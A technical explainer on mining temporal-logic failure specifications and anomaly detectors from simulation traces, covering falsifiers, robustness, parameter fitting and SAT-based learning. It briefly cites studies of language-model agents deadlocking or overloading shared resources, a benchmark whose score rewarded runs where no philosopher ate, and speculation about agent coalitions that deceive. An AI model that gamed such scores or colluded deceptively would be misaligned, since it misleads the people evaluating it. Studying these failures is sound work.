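# Mining failure specifications and anomaly detectors from simulation traces

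## Why a search for failures needs a definition of failure

Specification mining uses records of a system's runs to learn precise rules about how the system behaves. Engineers turn to it when nobody has written such rules down, or when the written ones are too vague for a computer to check. Anomaly detection, a related method, doesn't use explicit rules. Instead, a program learns what normal runs look like and scores each new run by how far it departs from them. Both methods matter for testing in simulation, where a computer can put a car, an aircraft or a group of software agents through thousands of situations and someone has to decide which runs went wrong.

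Specification mining comes from software engineering, where researchers in the early 2000s were already learning rules for the correct use of program libraries from logs of running programs. Jin, Donzé and colleagues (2013), in *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models*, applied it to control systems such as car transmissions and diesel engines, whose signals vary continuously. They did this because programs that search for failures were available, but the engineers who might have used them had no formal definition of failure.

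### What the search programs take as input

A simulator is a program that computes, step by step, how a system and its surroundings change. The surroundings include things the system doesn't control, such as wind, sensor noise or a pedestrian's movements, which a tester can vary from run to run. A trace is the time-stamped record of one run's observed variables. A nominal trace is one that someone has accepted as normal, working behaviour, and a faulty trace is one that someone has labelled as containing a failure.

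A specification is a precise statement that every trace either satisfies or violates, and a falsifier is a program that searches the simulator's inputs for a run that violates it. Ernst et al. (2021), in *ARCH-COMP 2021*, report on a competition between such tools. Each tool is given an executable model and a requirement already written in temporal logic, and has to find starting conditions and inputs that make the model violate the requirement.

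In the falsifier that Jin and colleagues built, for example, the user first describes the permitted inputs with a few numbers, such as the height and timing of a sudden step in the throttle. The program draws random starting values for these numbers, runs the simulation for each, and computes from the trace how close the run came to breaking the requirement. Nelder-Mead, a standard optimisation method, then adjusts the numbers to bring the run closer to a violation. Checking whether a system meets its requirement is undecidable in general for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, so a search that finds nothing does not prove that the system is correct.

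Adaptive stress testing (AST), described by Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, searches for the most likely run that ends in failure. It looks for the most likely one because in many settings a failure is almost always possible. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the lane too late for any driver to avoid it. The method needs a simulator, a probability density p(x | s) for the disturbance x in state s, and a set E of states in which the failure has happened. A reinforcement learning program, which learns by trial and reward, chooses disturbances x₀, x₁, … to maximise the product of the densities p(xₜ | sₜ), on condition that the final state lies in E. Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft.

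The user defines the set E, and in the published examples this is easy to do. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives three examples. For aircraft, E contains every state in which two planes are within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally. For a car at a crosswalk, E contains the states in which the car hits the pedestrian. For a pole balancing on a cart, E contains the states in which the pole leans too far or the cart has rolled too far from its start. The harm in these examples is physical and obvious, and the simulator already computes the variables needed to define it.

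A falsifier and an AST program both depend completely on the definition of the failure set E. More computing time does not help them recognise failures that E omits, because a run that goes badly in one of those ways reaches the time limit and is counted as finding nothing. AST's reward function even penalises such a run.

### Two logics for writing the definition

Most of the work on mined specifications uses one of two temporal logics. Linear temporal logic (LTL) deals with the order of events that are true or false at each step. Suppose that a simulator of a computing service logs two such events, "submitted" and "finished". Besides the usual "not", "and", "or" and "implies" (→), LTL has four main operators, which Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, set out in their survey of the field:

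- X φ: φ holds at the next step.
- F φ ("eventually"): φ holds now or at some later step.
- G φ ("always"): φ holds now and at every later step.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that.

The formula G(submitted → F finished) means that after every submission some job finishes, at once or later. Logicians traditionally read such formulas over infinite sequences, but a simulation trace is finite, so "eventually" (F) means "before the trace ends". A healthy run therefore violates the formula if its trace stops just after a submission.

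Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces the true-or-false events with inequalities over measured quantities and attaches time intervals to the operators. G_[0,10](speed ≤ 120) means that the speed stays at or below 120 from time 0 to time 10, and F_[0,10](speed ≤ 120) that it is at or below 120 at least once in that interval. An operator without an interval covers the whole trace. Jin and colleagues use as their running example a model of a four-speed automatic transmission with the requirement

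G(speed ≤ 120) ∧ G(RPM ≤ 4500),

that is, the car never goes faster than 120 miles per hour and the engine never turns faster than 4,500 times a minute. Their simulations showed that the model breaks both halves.

### Robustness

A plain verdict of "satisfied" or "violated" gives a search program little to work with, since nearly all runs of a mature system satisfy the specification and look equally good. STL has a second reading that yields a number. The robustness ρ of a trace says by how much the trace satisfies a formula (positive) or violates it (negative). Any inequality can take the form f(x) ≥ 0, so that speed ≤ 120 becomes 120 − speed ≥ 0, and the value of f is its robustness at that moment. The rest follows by recursion from the inside of the formula outwards:

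- ρ(¬φ) at time t is −ρ(φ) at time t.
- ρ(φ ∧ ψ) is the minimum of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ).
- ρ(φ ∨ ψ) is the maximum of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ).
- ρ(G_[a,b] φ) at time t is the minimum of ρ(φ) over all times from t + a to t + b.
- ρ(F_[a,b] φ) at time t is the maximum of ρ(φ) over the same times.

"And" and "always" take the minimum ρ because one violated part or moment is enough to violate the formula. "Or" and "eventually" take the maximum because one satisfied part or moment is enough to satisfy it. For each time t′ in its interval, "until" takes the smaller of ρ(ψ) at t′ and the lowest ρ(φ) before t′, and then takes the largest of these values over all t′. A falsifier tries to make ρ for the whole formula negative.

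Robustness can depend on the choice of units. In the transmission example, a trace that peaks at 110 miles per hour and 4,400 revolutions per minute has robustness min(10, 100) = 10. This compares miles per hour with revolutions per minute, so changing the units could change which half of the requirement governs the search. Jin and colleagues also found that requirements about discrete quantities, such as which gear is engaged, produce a flat robustness function, which gives an optimiser no slope to follow.

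### A queue with six readings

In a small example, several simulated agents submit jobs to a shared queue and take jobs from it. The simulator records the backlog q, the number of jobs waiting, at six times numbered 0 to 5. Engineers have accepted three traces, A, B and C, as nominal. In each, the backlog builds up and then drains. Three further traces are test cases. In "runaway" the backlog grows without limit. In "frozen" the agents are deadlocked, waiting on one another, and no job finishes. "Quiet" is a harmless day on which almost no work arrives.

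An engineer who worries about overload would probably write G(q ≤ 10): the backlog never exceeds ten.

| Trace | Backlog q at times 0 to 5 | What happened | Robustness of G(q ≤ 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 6, 5, 3, 2 | nominal | +4 |
| B | 1, 3, 7, 6, 4, 2 | nominal | +3 |
| C | 2, 5, 8, 7, 4, 3 | nominal | +2 |
| Runaway | 2, 5, 9, 12, 15, 18 | overload | −8 |
| Frozen | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | deadlock | +7 |
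| Quiet | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | harmless slow day | +9 |

On trace A the margins 10 − q are 8, 6, 4, 5, 7 and 8, and "always" takes the lowest, so the robustness is +4. On runaway the margins fall from 8 to −8, so the rule catches the overload. On frozen every margin is 7, so the robustness is +7. The rule misses the deadlock and ranks that run as safer than all three nominal runs. A falsifier that minimises robustness would move away from deadlocks.

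Since the nominal backlogs drain, the engineer might add a second clause, F_[3,5](q ≤ 4), which requires the backlog to be at most four at some time from 3 to 5. On A, the values of 4 − q at those times are −1, 1 and 2, so the robustness is +2. On frozen, they are all 1, so the deadlock also passes, with robustness +1. Joining the two clauses with "and" still gives frozen a positive robustness, min(7, 1) = +1.

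Unlike in A, B and C, the backlog in the frozen trace never rises. F(q ≥ 4), which requires the backlog to reach at least 4 at some point, holds on all three nominal traces and fails on the frozen trace by 1. It also fails on the quiet trace, by 3, so the engineer would get a stronger alarm for the slow day than for the deadlock.

Part of the problem is that the simulator records only the backlog, q. A backlog that stays at 3 can mean that jobs have stalled or that a new job arrives each time an old one finishes, and q is the same in both cases. If the simulator also logged events, the LTL formula G(submitted → F finished) would catch a deadlock in which agents had submitted jobs and none ever finished. But someone has to think of stalled jobs before deciding to log those events.

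### Why nobody has the complete definition

For a queue with one variable, an experienced engineer would find a workable definition of failure after a few tries. Industrial systems are harder. Jin and colleagues describe their requirements as "imprecise, non-modular, evolving, or even simply unknown", and give examples such as "better fuel-efficiency" and "signal should eventually settle". To write the second of these in STL, an engineer must specify what value the signal settles to, how soon, and how much it may wobble afterwards, and often nobody has decided. Control designers commonly compare plots of test runs with the informal text and use their judgement instead. For old controller code refined over years, the people who could have supplied these details may have left.

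Working on autonomous systems has not led developers to specify requirements more formally. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development (2025)* reports a survey of practitioners that covered 51 autonomous components. Their developers wrote requirements in natural language more than twice as often as in any formal notation, and for 31 of the components they specified requirements in the same way as for non-autonomous ones. Neider and Roy call the lack of formal specifications a major bottleneck for verification as a whole, because people still write them by hand, which is tedious and error-prone.

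Rules about failure are harder to check for components that learn from data. A rule about collisions refers to objects, distances and times, while a neural network that processes camera images works on pixels and internal features. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue that engineers have to build an explicit description of the scene, with named objects and relations, before they can check such a rule. Errors in the perception system carry over into that description, so a correctly written formula can still give the wrong verdict if a pedestrian is missing from the data.

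Requirements also go out of date. On 20 December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before they proceed. Waymo introduced these requests as a precaution early in its deployment and says they worked well in smaller outages. That day, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and a spike in requests created a backlog that delayed the answers and added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

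### Failures that belong to no single agent

The San Francisco jam was a failure because too many cars stopped to ask at once. Stopping to ask when in doubt is a cautious rule for one car, and a test of one car against that rule would have passed. Smith adds in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the taxis were blocking other taxis, a kind of gridlock that is difficult to clear if the operator treats each vehicle as independent.

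In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove the general point with two agents. The first sends a number i to the second and stops. The second runs a dangerous program if it receives the number j, and otherwise stops. Alone, neither does harm, since the first never runs the dangerous program and the second receives no message. Together they are unsafe exactly when i = j. No list of approved agents can solve this, because each agent also belongs to some safe pair and would qualify for the list.

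The same thing happens in experiments with language models, without any such contrivance. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had groups of three or four agents decide in each round whether to request one unit of a resource that could serve only one or two of them. Each request is legitimate on its own, and only the total can overload the resource. If each agent had decided by tossing a suitably weighted coin, three agents would have overloaded a capacity of one in 25.9% of rounds, and four agents a capacity of two in 31.25%. Groups of smaller models overloaded the resource in 53.8% of rounds and groups of larger models in 72.5%. The gap is weak evidence that model size matters, since the runs differed in other ways as well, but both rates are far above those expected from coin tosses. Mori and Johnson attribute this to the agents seeing the same history, reasoning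 alike and therefore making the same choices.

The dining philosophers problem is a classic test case for deadlock. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up their left fork at once, they all wait forever, even though each made a permissible move. In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) replaced the philosophers with copies of one language model and let them act simultaneously. GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%, compared with 13.3% for random moves.

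The benchmark needed two definitions of deadlock. The first applies when every fork is taken and no philosopher holds two. The second applies when a run reaches the time limit before everyone has eaten enough. When the philosophers acted in turn, Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 60% of runs, largely through long standoffs in which agents chose to wait. Only the second definition covers these standoffs because, like the frozen queue, they stop progress without meeting the obvious definition of failure.

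A later experiment shows what happens without that second clause. *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) gives each run one point for ending without deadlock and up to half a point for meals, with small deductions for unequal meals and idling. Deadlock here means only that every philosopher holds exactly one fork and waits for the other. The model Mistral-Small 24B averaged 0.827 with five philosophers, close to the best scores in the comparison, although no philosopher ate anything in its 30 runs. It deadlocked in 16.7% of runs, which left an average of 0.833 before a 0.006 deduction for idling. A second model scored 1.0 in every condition, even though the software could not read its output as actions.

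Inspecting agents one at a time would not have revealed any of this. In *Agentic Microphysics*, Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) expect the same to be true of rumours that spread through a population and of coalitions that deceive even though no member would do so alone. In principle, failure can be defined over the whole group, since, as Franco and Gershenson note, a group taken as a whole is simply a bigger agent. The backlog q is already a group-level variable. But it is hard to know which joint variable to watch and which pattern in it to forbid, because many threats, as Franco and Gershenson also note, are not known in advance.

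Two methods can derive a definition of failure from the traces. The first mines a temporal logic specification by fitting or constructing a formula from recorded runs. A falsifier can then use this specification like a hand-written one. The second learns an anomaly score, which measures how far a trace departs from normal behaviour, and treats every run above some threshold as a suspected failure. Given only A, B and C, either method would have to flag the runaway and frozen traces but not the quiet one.

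## Fitting thresholds and deadlines to a formula template

In the queue example, the engineer guessed the limit of ten jobs. Engineers often know what kind of rule a system should follow but not which numbers belong in it, such as the level a backlog should stay below or the time within which a pressure should settle. In the simplest form of specification mining, a person writes a template, which is a formula with some of its numbers left open, and a program fits those numbers to the traces. LTL has no numbers to leave open, so its templates omit events instead. For example, G F ? leaves open which event has to keep recurring. Neider and Roy describe templates as a way for users to bring their knowledge of the system into the learning.

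### Which values fit

Asarin, Donzé and colleagues (2012), in *Parametric Identification of Temporal Properties*, introduced parametric signal temporal logic (PSTL), in which a letter can stand in for any threshold or time bound of an STL formula. A letter in place of a threshold is a scale parameter, usually written π, and a letter in place of a time bound is a time parameter, usually written τ. For the queue, an engineer might write the template

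G_[τ,5](q ≤ π),

which requires the backlog q to stay at or below π from time τ until the last reading at time 5. Setting τ = 4 and π = 4 turns it into an ordinary STL formula.

The validity domain of a template is the set of parameter values for which a trace satisfies the resulting formula. For several traces, it is the set of values that work for all of them. In the queue example, π must be at least as high as the highest backlog that A, B or C reaches from time τ onwards:

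| Start time τ | Smallest π that fits A, B and C | Is the formula tight? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | yes |
| 1 | 8 | no, τ = 0 also works |
| 2 | 8 | no, τ = 0 also works |
| 3 | 7 | yes |
| 4 | 4 | yes |
| 5 | 3 | yes |

Larger values of π also fit, but they make the rule less informative. For example, all three traces satisfy "the backlog never exceeds 1,000", but that bound is too loose to be useful. Asarin and colleagues point out that simulations only supply examples of what can happen, so it is natural to look for the strictest formulas that the traces satisfy. A formula is tight if the traces satisfy it but would violate it if any parameter were slightly stricter.

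The table has four tight answers because an earlier start requires a higher limit. "At most 8 from the beginning" and "at most 4 from time 4" are both true, and neither implies the other. A set of best trade-offs like this is called a Pareto front.

Tight formulas leave no margin. Trace C reaches a backlog of exactly 8, so its robustness for G(q ≤ 8) is zero, and a normal day with nine waiting jobs would violate the rule. Asarin and colleagues note that tightness and robustness conflict, and that values deep inside the validity domain may be safer. But a program that only maximised robustness would choose the loosest values available. Jin and colleagues remark that, for a car, it would return something like "never faster than 200 miles per hour".

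Computing a validity domain exactly is slow. Asarin and colleagues tried it on a template with three parameters. The template requires that if a signal rises above a threshold, it drops back below it by a deadline and stays there for some time. With 8 samples, the computation took 3 seconds. With 16, it took 84 seconds and produced 37,709 inequalities, and with 32 it exceeded the ten-minute limit. An approximate search handled the full signal of 1,024 samples because it exploited monotonicity.

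### Monotonicity and binary search

A template is monotonic in a parameter if moving that parameter in one direction can never turn a satisfied formula into a violated one. G(q ≤ π) is monotonically increasing in π because a trace that satisfies it for one value of π also satisfies it for every larger value. For example, if the backlog q never exceeds 8, it also never exceeds 9.

This allows a binary search, which halves the range of candidates with each test. Suppose π is a whole number from 0 to 20, and the traces A, B and C violate the formula at 0 and satisfy it at 20. The program tries 10, which works, then 5 and 7, which both fail, and then 8, which works. Since 7 fails, the tight value is 8, found after four tests between the endpoints.

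The number of tests saved by binary search grows quickly with the number of parameters. Trying every combination of 100 values for each of three parameters takes a million tests, whereas three binary searches take about 21.

To fit several parameters, Jin and colleagues have the user give a range for each one. The program tests the values in these ranges that make the formula easiest to satisfy. If the traces violate the formula even with those values, no values in the ranges fit. The program also tests the strictest values, and if the traces satisfy the formula with those, it warns that the result may not be tight. Otherwise it starts from the easiest values and tightens one parameter at a time by binary search, to a precision δ that the user chooses, while holding the others fixed.

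The order in which the program tightens the parameters affects the result. In the queue example, the easiest combination to satisfy is τ = 5 and π = 20. If the program tightens τ first, τ falls to 0, and π can then fall only to 8. If it tightens π first, π falls to 3, and τ then has to stay at 5. Neither order produces "at most 4 from time 4", which is arguably the best description of a backlog that drains. To get it, the engineer would have to limit τ to at most 4 and tighten π first, or map the whole Pareto front.

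Jin and colleagues let the user set the order. In the 2015 journal version of their work, they fitted a template for how quickly the air-fuel mixture in a petrol engine settles after a disturbance. When they prioritized a small error, they got an error of 0.005 and a settling time of 1.405. Prioritizing speed cut the settling time to 1.244 but raised the error to 0.0075. Both results are useful to a designer, since one describes how closely the controller can track its target and the other how fast it responds.

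Some templates are not monotonic. The template F_[τ,τ+1](q ≥ 8) requires the backlog to reach 8 at time τ or τ + 1. Trace C, which reaches 8 only at time 2, satisfies it for τ = 1 and τ = 2 but not for τ = 0 or τ = 3, so a binary search could easily miss the values that work. Jin and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide for every template whether it is monotonic. In practice they use an SMT solver, which checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. The solver took about a tenth of a second to settle the question for each of four sample templates.

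A more recent method fits time bounds by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that most improves a score. This normally fails for time bounds because a reading is either inside the interval or outside it, so the robustness has no useful slope. Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues (2025) blur the edges of the interval in *STLCG++*, so that robustness changes gradually as the edges move. They tested this on noisy artificial signals of 20 time steps that were positive only between 23% and 59% of the way through. The task was to find the longest interval [a, b] in which the signals stay positive, using a score that penalised violations and rewarded length. After 5,000 gradient steps of about 122 microseconds each, the program had found an interval consistent with the true one.

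The software can also evaluate 90,000 intervals at once in under 2 milliseconds, whereas its predecessor took about 5 seconds for 190. Kapoor and colleagues suggest using this speed to search coarsely over many intervals first, then running gradient descent from the best ones, because gradient descent can get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

### Fit, falsify, refit

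A formula fitted to a fixed set of traces describes only those traces, and the next simulation may violate it. Jin and colleagues therefore combined the fitting program with a falsifier, in a loop:

1. Simulate the system on an ordinary input to obtain a first trace.
2. Fit the tightest formula that all the traces collected so far satisfy.
3. Run the falsifier to search for an input that makes the system violate this formula.
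4. If it finds one, add the new trace to the collection and return to step 2.
5. If it finds none, stop and return the formula.

Jin and colleagues illustrate the loop in their slides with three rounds of made-up numbers for an engine. From the first traces, the program sets limits of 5 milliseconds on settling time and 5 kilopascals on overshoot, the amount by which the pressure exceeds its target. The falsifier finds runs that exceed these limits, so the program raises them to 5.3 and 5.1. After more counterexamples, the program raises them to 6.3 and 5.6. The falsifier then finds no further counterexamples, and the loop stops.

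Any falsifier can perform the third step. Jin and colleagues used S-TaLiRo and a falsifier they added to their own toolbox, Breach. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) explores language models in this role, with a car transmission as its running example.

The loop's stopping does not prove that the formula holds, whichever falsifier it uses, because falsification is undecidable in general. Jin and colleagues argue that the result is still useful, since a formula that extensive simulation fails to falsify is likely to be close to the true limit. Their experiments show that how close depends on the template.

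### Results on a car transmission

The first case study used the previous section's model of a four-speed automatic transmission, which exceeds both 120 miles per hour and 4,500 revolutions per minute (rpm). To find out by how much, Jin and colleagues replaced the two limits with parameters. The loop returned limits of 155 miles per hour and 4,858 rpm, after 496 simulations with the Breach falsifier and 255 with S-TaLiRo.

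These values are easy to check, because the car reaches both maxima when the driver holds the throttle fully open. In the 2015 version, the loop found them in every test, but the number of simulations it needed depended on how many parameters described the input. It needed 120 simulations with one parameter and one starting point for the search, and 2,362 with four parameters and ten starting points.

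Another template describes performance by specifying that the car cannot reach 100 miles per hour within τ seconds while the engine stays below π rpm. Jin and colleagues fitted it with both parameter orders. One order gave 12.2 seconds and 4,997 rpm after 411 simulations with Breach. The precision for τ was 0.1 seconds, so the loop had also found a run in which the car reached 100 miles per hour in 12.3 seconds. The 4,997 rpm limit has no effect because the engine never exceeds 4,858 rpm. The other order gave about 3,273 rpm and 49.9 seconds after 709 simulations. These values describe how gently a driver can reach the same speed.

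The third template shows how wrong a surviving formula can be. It requires the transmission to stay in second gear for at least τ seconds after shifting into it, because rapid shifting makes for a jerky ride. In 2015, Jin and colleagues ran the loop three times, with different numbers of random starting points for the falsifier:

| Starting points | Mined minimum time in second gear | Simulations |
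|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.05 s | 77 |
| 100 | 0.137 s | 243 |
| 1,000 | 0.059 s | 1,246 |

The loop stopped normally each time. But the third run shows that the model can leave second gear after about 0.06 seconds, so the formulas from the first two runs are false, and the first is off by a factor of almost 18. Because robustness is flat for a discrete quantity such as the gear, the falsifier depends on a lucky starting point. A run with 10,000 starting points could find a still shorter time.

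In *Mining Parametric Temporal Logic Properties in Model Based Design for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Hoxha, Dokhanchi and Fainekos (2015) avoid this problem by reporting only which parameter values are wrong, since a single counterexample is enough to show that. Their program searches over inputs and parameter values together and returns the region of values it has falsified. For the gear template, it could report that any promised minimum above 0.06 seconds is false, without making a claim about shorter ones.

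A proof is possible under tighter restrictions. *Optimization-Based Model Checking and Trace Synthesis for Complex STL Specifications* (2024) sets a time horizon and limits how often the conditions in a formula can switch between true and false. Within these limits, it looks for a trace that satisfies a given formula or a proof that none exists. A proof that no trace satisfies the negation of a mined formula would show that no run within the limits violates the formula.

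*Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (Li, Wang and Cleaveland, 2025) offers a statistical guarantee instead. It learns STL formulas that classify traces, and uses conformal prediction to give each new trace a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The guarantee assumes that new traces come from the same source as the calibration traces. That assumption is hard to defend in a falsification loop, which seeks out unusual traces.

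### An unknown fault in a diesel engine

The second case study was an industrial model of the air-supply control system of an experimental diesel engine. The model had more than 4,000 blocks, the basic units of models in the simulation software Simulink, and included lookup tables and abrupt switches between modes. The test input was a sudden step in the fuel injection rate at constant engine speed, and the output was the pressure in the intake manifold, the chamber that distributes air to the cylinders.

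Jin and colleagues first mined the overshoot, using a template that requires the pressure to stay below π after the step. The falsifier rejected seven candidate values of π but failed to reject the eighth. This took 7,000 simulations and 13 hours.

They then turned to how the pressure settles, with the template

G_[τ,∞)(|x| < π),

where x is the difference between the pressure and its target value. From time τ on, the error has to stay smaller than π. A control designer told them that a short settling time mattered more than a small error, as long as the error stayed within 10% of the signal's amplitude, so they gave priority to τ.

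The loop stopped after four rounds with the settling time τ almost at the end of the simulation and the error still above the tolerance. The falsifier had found a run in which the pressure kept oscillating and never settled. The designers had not expected this and confirmed that it was a real bug. Jin and colleagues traced it to a wrong value in one of the lookup tables, which store precomputed results.

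The designers corrected the fault and simplified the model to about 3,000 blocks. When Jin and colleagues mined the new version's settling time, the loop took 18 rounds and about nine hours, and the worst run it found no longer showed the oscillation.

Nobody had told the program to look for oscillations. An engineer searching for them directly would have had to write a formula with a particular amplitude, frequency and starting time, and nobody knew these values. The settling template did not need them, because a signal that keeps oscillating fails to settle whatever its frequency. Each candidate formula also set the falsifier a target just beyond the worst run so far, which pushed the search towards less and less stable behaviour.

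Even so, people contributed much of the finding. They decided that the pressure ought to settle and wrote a template for it. The designer supplied the tolerance and the priority, without which a late settling time and a large error would have had no special significance, and the designers judged that the oscillation was a fault. The overshoot template could not have exposed the oscillation in the same way, since it returns only a peak. An oscillation would have raised π if its peak was high and otherwise left it unchanged.

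### How refitting can absorb a failure

In the queue example, with the template G(q ≤ π) and no supplied tolerance, the loop starts with the nominal traces A, B and C and fits π = 8. The falsifier then looks for a run with a higher backlog and finds a real failure, the runaway trace, which peaks at 18 and has a robustness of 8 − 18 = −10.

But the loop treats the trace as a counterexample, adds it to the collection and refits π to 18. If the simulator cannot produce a higher backlog within the six readings, the falsifier finds no more counterexamples and the loop returns G(q ≤ 18). The runaway trace satisfies this formula, as do the other five, so the specification now permits an overload that violated the first formula. Anyone who later tests a new version of the queue against G(q ≤ 18) will get no alarm from the same overload.

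The algorithm is meant to describe the model as it is. In their slides, Jin and colleagues call the mined values "'as-is' properties" and include a step for asking the designer whether they are acceptable. This step matters for the transmission, whose mined limit of 155 miles per hour accurately describes a model that was supposed to stay below 120. An engineer with only the mined formula would have no way of knowing about the original limit.

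Loosening the formula is sometimes right. If the falsifier had returned a busy but harmless day with a backlog of nine, π = 9 would have been a better rule than π = 8. The loop cannot distinguish the two cases because it treats both traces only as runs with a backlog above 8.

One safeguard is to limit the parameter's range in advance. If the engineer caps π at 10, no permitted value fits the runaway trace, and the fitting program reports this instead of returning a looser rule. The engineer then has to look at the trace. Choosing the limit requires a rough idea of what is unacceptable, much like the 10% tolerance in the diesel study, but not an exact threshold.

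Another option is to label the traces. *Synthesizing Trajectory Queries from Examples* (2026) describes a search that learns from both positive and negative examples and uses monotonicity to discard regions of parameter values. In the queue example, the nominal trace C rules out every π below 8. If someone labels the runaway trace as faulty, the formula must reject it, which rules out every π of 18 or more. Any value from 8 to 17 separates the two traces, and nothing in the data favours one over another. The label prevents absorption, but a person has to label each new counterexample.

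Researchers who evaluate similar tools for ordinary software try to avoid absorption. *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg, 2026) compares two programs that infer rules about Java code from test runs. Daikon, the established tool, fills in a fixed library of templates, while the researchers' own tool, Oca, has a language model propose the rules. Both discard any rule that a test run contradicts. For each of 25 known bugs, Arvan and colleagues inferred the rules without the tests that reveal the bug, then ran those tests. They counted a bug as exposed if its tests broke a rule that held throughout the corrected program. Oca exposed 9 of the bugs and Daikon 4.

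In one case, both tools inferred that a method that adds up squared errors should never return a negative number. For one input, a rounding error made the method return about −7 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the runs used for inference had included that input, both tools would have discarded the rule and missed the bug. Arvan and colleagues could exclude it because they already knew which tests revealed the bug, but nobody knows that in advance in a falsification loop.

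The opposite policy, treating every counterexample as a bug, would raise false alarms for rules that do not follow from the program's intended behaviour. Two reviewers, with a third to settle disagreements, examined 50 rules from each tool without knowing which tool had produced them. They judged that 38 of Daikon's rules and 9 of Oca's were of this kind and had survived only because no test contradicted them.

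A single threshold can need both policies at different times. *Code-Augur* (2026) describes a tool that infers rules from source code and treats violations as possible bugs. In gpsd, a program that reads data from GPS receivers, the tool inferred that the number of visible satellites must stay below a fixed maximum. A crafted data packet could push the number to 256. This was a real bug, and refitting the rule would have hidden it. Over the next four months, the same rule exposed an incomplete repair and a family of related bugs, and then the maximum itself turned out to be too low.

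## Learning a whole formula from nominal and faulty traces

A label on the runaway trace stops a program from loosening a threshold to fit it, but someone still has to supply the template. With labelled nominal and faulty traces, a program can also search for the formula's structure. Neider and Roy define the task as finding a smallest formula that every nominal trace satisfies and every faulty trace violates. Researchers call this passive learning, because the program cannot ask for more traces.

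LTL works with true-or-false events, so an engineer first has to turn the backlog q into events. Suppose the simulator logs "falls" whenever q is lower than at the previous reading, and "over ten" whenever q exceeds 10. In the nominal traces A, B and C, the backlog peaks at time 2 and then drains. "Falls" is true at times 3, 4 and 5 in all three, and "over ten" is never true. In the runaway trace, "falls" is never true, and "over ten" is true at times 3, 4 and 5.

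### Why the formula has to be small

Without a limit on size, the task is trivial. Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, describe a formula that always works. For each nominal trace α and faulty trace β, a program finds the first step at which they differ and writes a formula φ_{α,β} that describes α at that step, using a chain of "next" operators. It then joins the pieces:

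⋁_α ⋀_β φ_{α,β}

In the queue example, each nominal trace first differs from the runaway trace at time 3, so the result can be `X X X falls`, which means the backlog falls at time 3. This separates the four traces, but a normal day on which the backlog peaked one reading later would violate it. With 500 traces of each kind, the formula would have 250,000 pieces. Neider and Gavran call this overfitting and look for the smallest formula instead, partly because small formulas are easier for people to read.

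They measure a formula's size by its number of distinct subformulas. F falls has size 2, because its subformulas are "falls" and the formula itself. G ¬(over ten) has size 3, and X X X falls has size 4.

### Searching with a SAT solver

A SAT solver is a program that looks for values of true-or-false variables that make a logical statement true. Neider and Gavran use one to find a smallest LTL formula that separates the nominal traces from the faulty ones. For a given size n, their program writes a statement that can be made true exactly when some formula of size n separates the traces. It starts with n = 1 and raises n until the solver succeeds.

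The unknown formula is a graph with n numbered nodes, one for each subformula. Node n stands for the whole formula, and every node has a higher number than the nodes below it. The statement uses three groups of variables:

- x_{i,λ} is true if node i carries the label λ, which is either an event or an operator.
- l_{i,j} and r_{i,j} are true if node j is the left or right child of node i.
- y_{i,t}^u is true if the subformula at node i holds at time t of trace u.

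Some constraints ensure that the graph is a proper formula. For example, each node has exactly one label, and node 1 is an event. Others tie the y variables to the meaning of the labels. If node i is labeled "or" and has children j and k, then y_{i,t}^u must be true exactly when y_{j,t}^u or y_{k,t}^u is true. Finally, y_{n,0}^u must be true for every nominal trace and false for every faulty one.

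In the queue example, a formula of size 1 can only be one of the two events at time 0. Both are false then on A, B and C, so no solution exists. For size 2, the statement has 70 variables, and the solver finds a solution with "falls" at node 1 and F at node 2. The program therefore returns the formula F falls, which means that the backlog falls at some point.

F falls is the only formula of size 2 that works here. In general, several formulas with different meanings can tie for smallest. Neider and Gavran's program does not rank them, but a user can request alternatives. They demonstrated the program by trying to understand what had caused inconsistent runs of a protocol that a group of servers uses to elect a leader.

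### Wrong labels and wrong readings

A program that must fit every trace also fits the errors in the data. In *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data*, Gaglione, Neider and colleagues (2021) allow a formula to misclassify some traces. They define its loss as the fraction of traces it misclassifies, and look for the smallest formula whose loss is at most a chosen limit κ.

They do this with a MaxSAT solver, which must satisfy the hard constraints and satisfies the soft ones as far as possible. The rules for building and evaluating the formula are hard constraints. The requirement that each trace be classified correctly is a soft constraint, with a weight of one divided by the number of traces.

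Gaglione and colleagues compared this with the original SAT method on 148 sets of traces made from common LTL patterns:

| Method | Noise | Timeouts (of 148) | Average time | Average formula size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | none | 36 | 293 s | 3.76 |
| MaxSAT, κ = 0.05 | none | 27 | 218 s | 2.86 |
| SAT | 5% | 124 | 781 s | 5.96 |
| MaxSAT, κ = 0.05 | 5% | 87 | 549 s | 2.95 |

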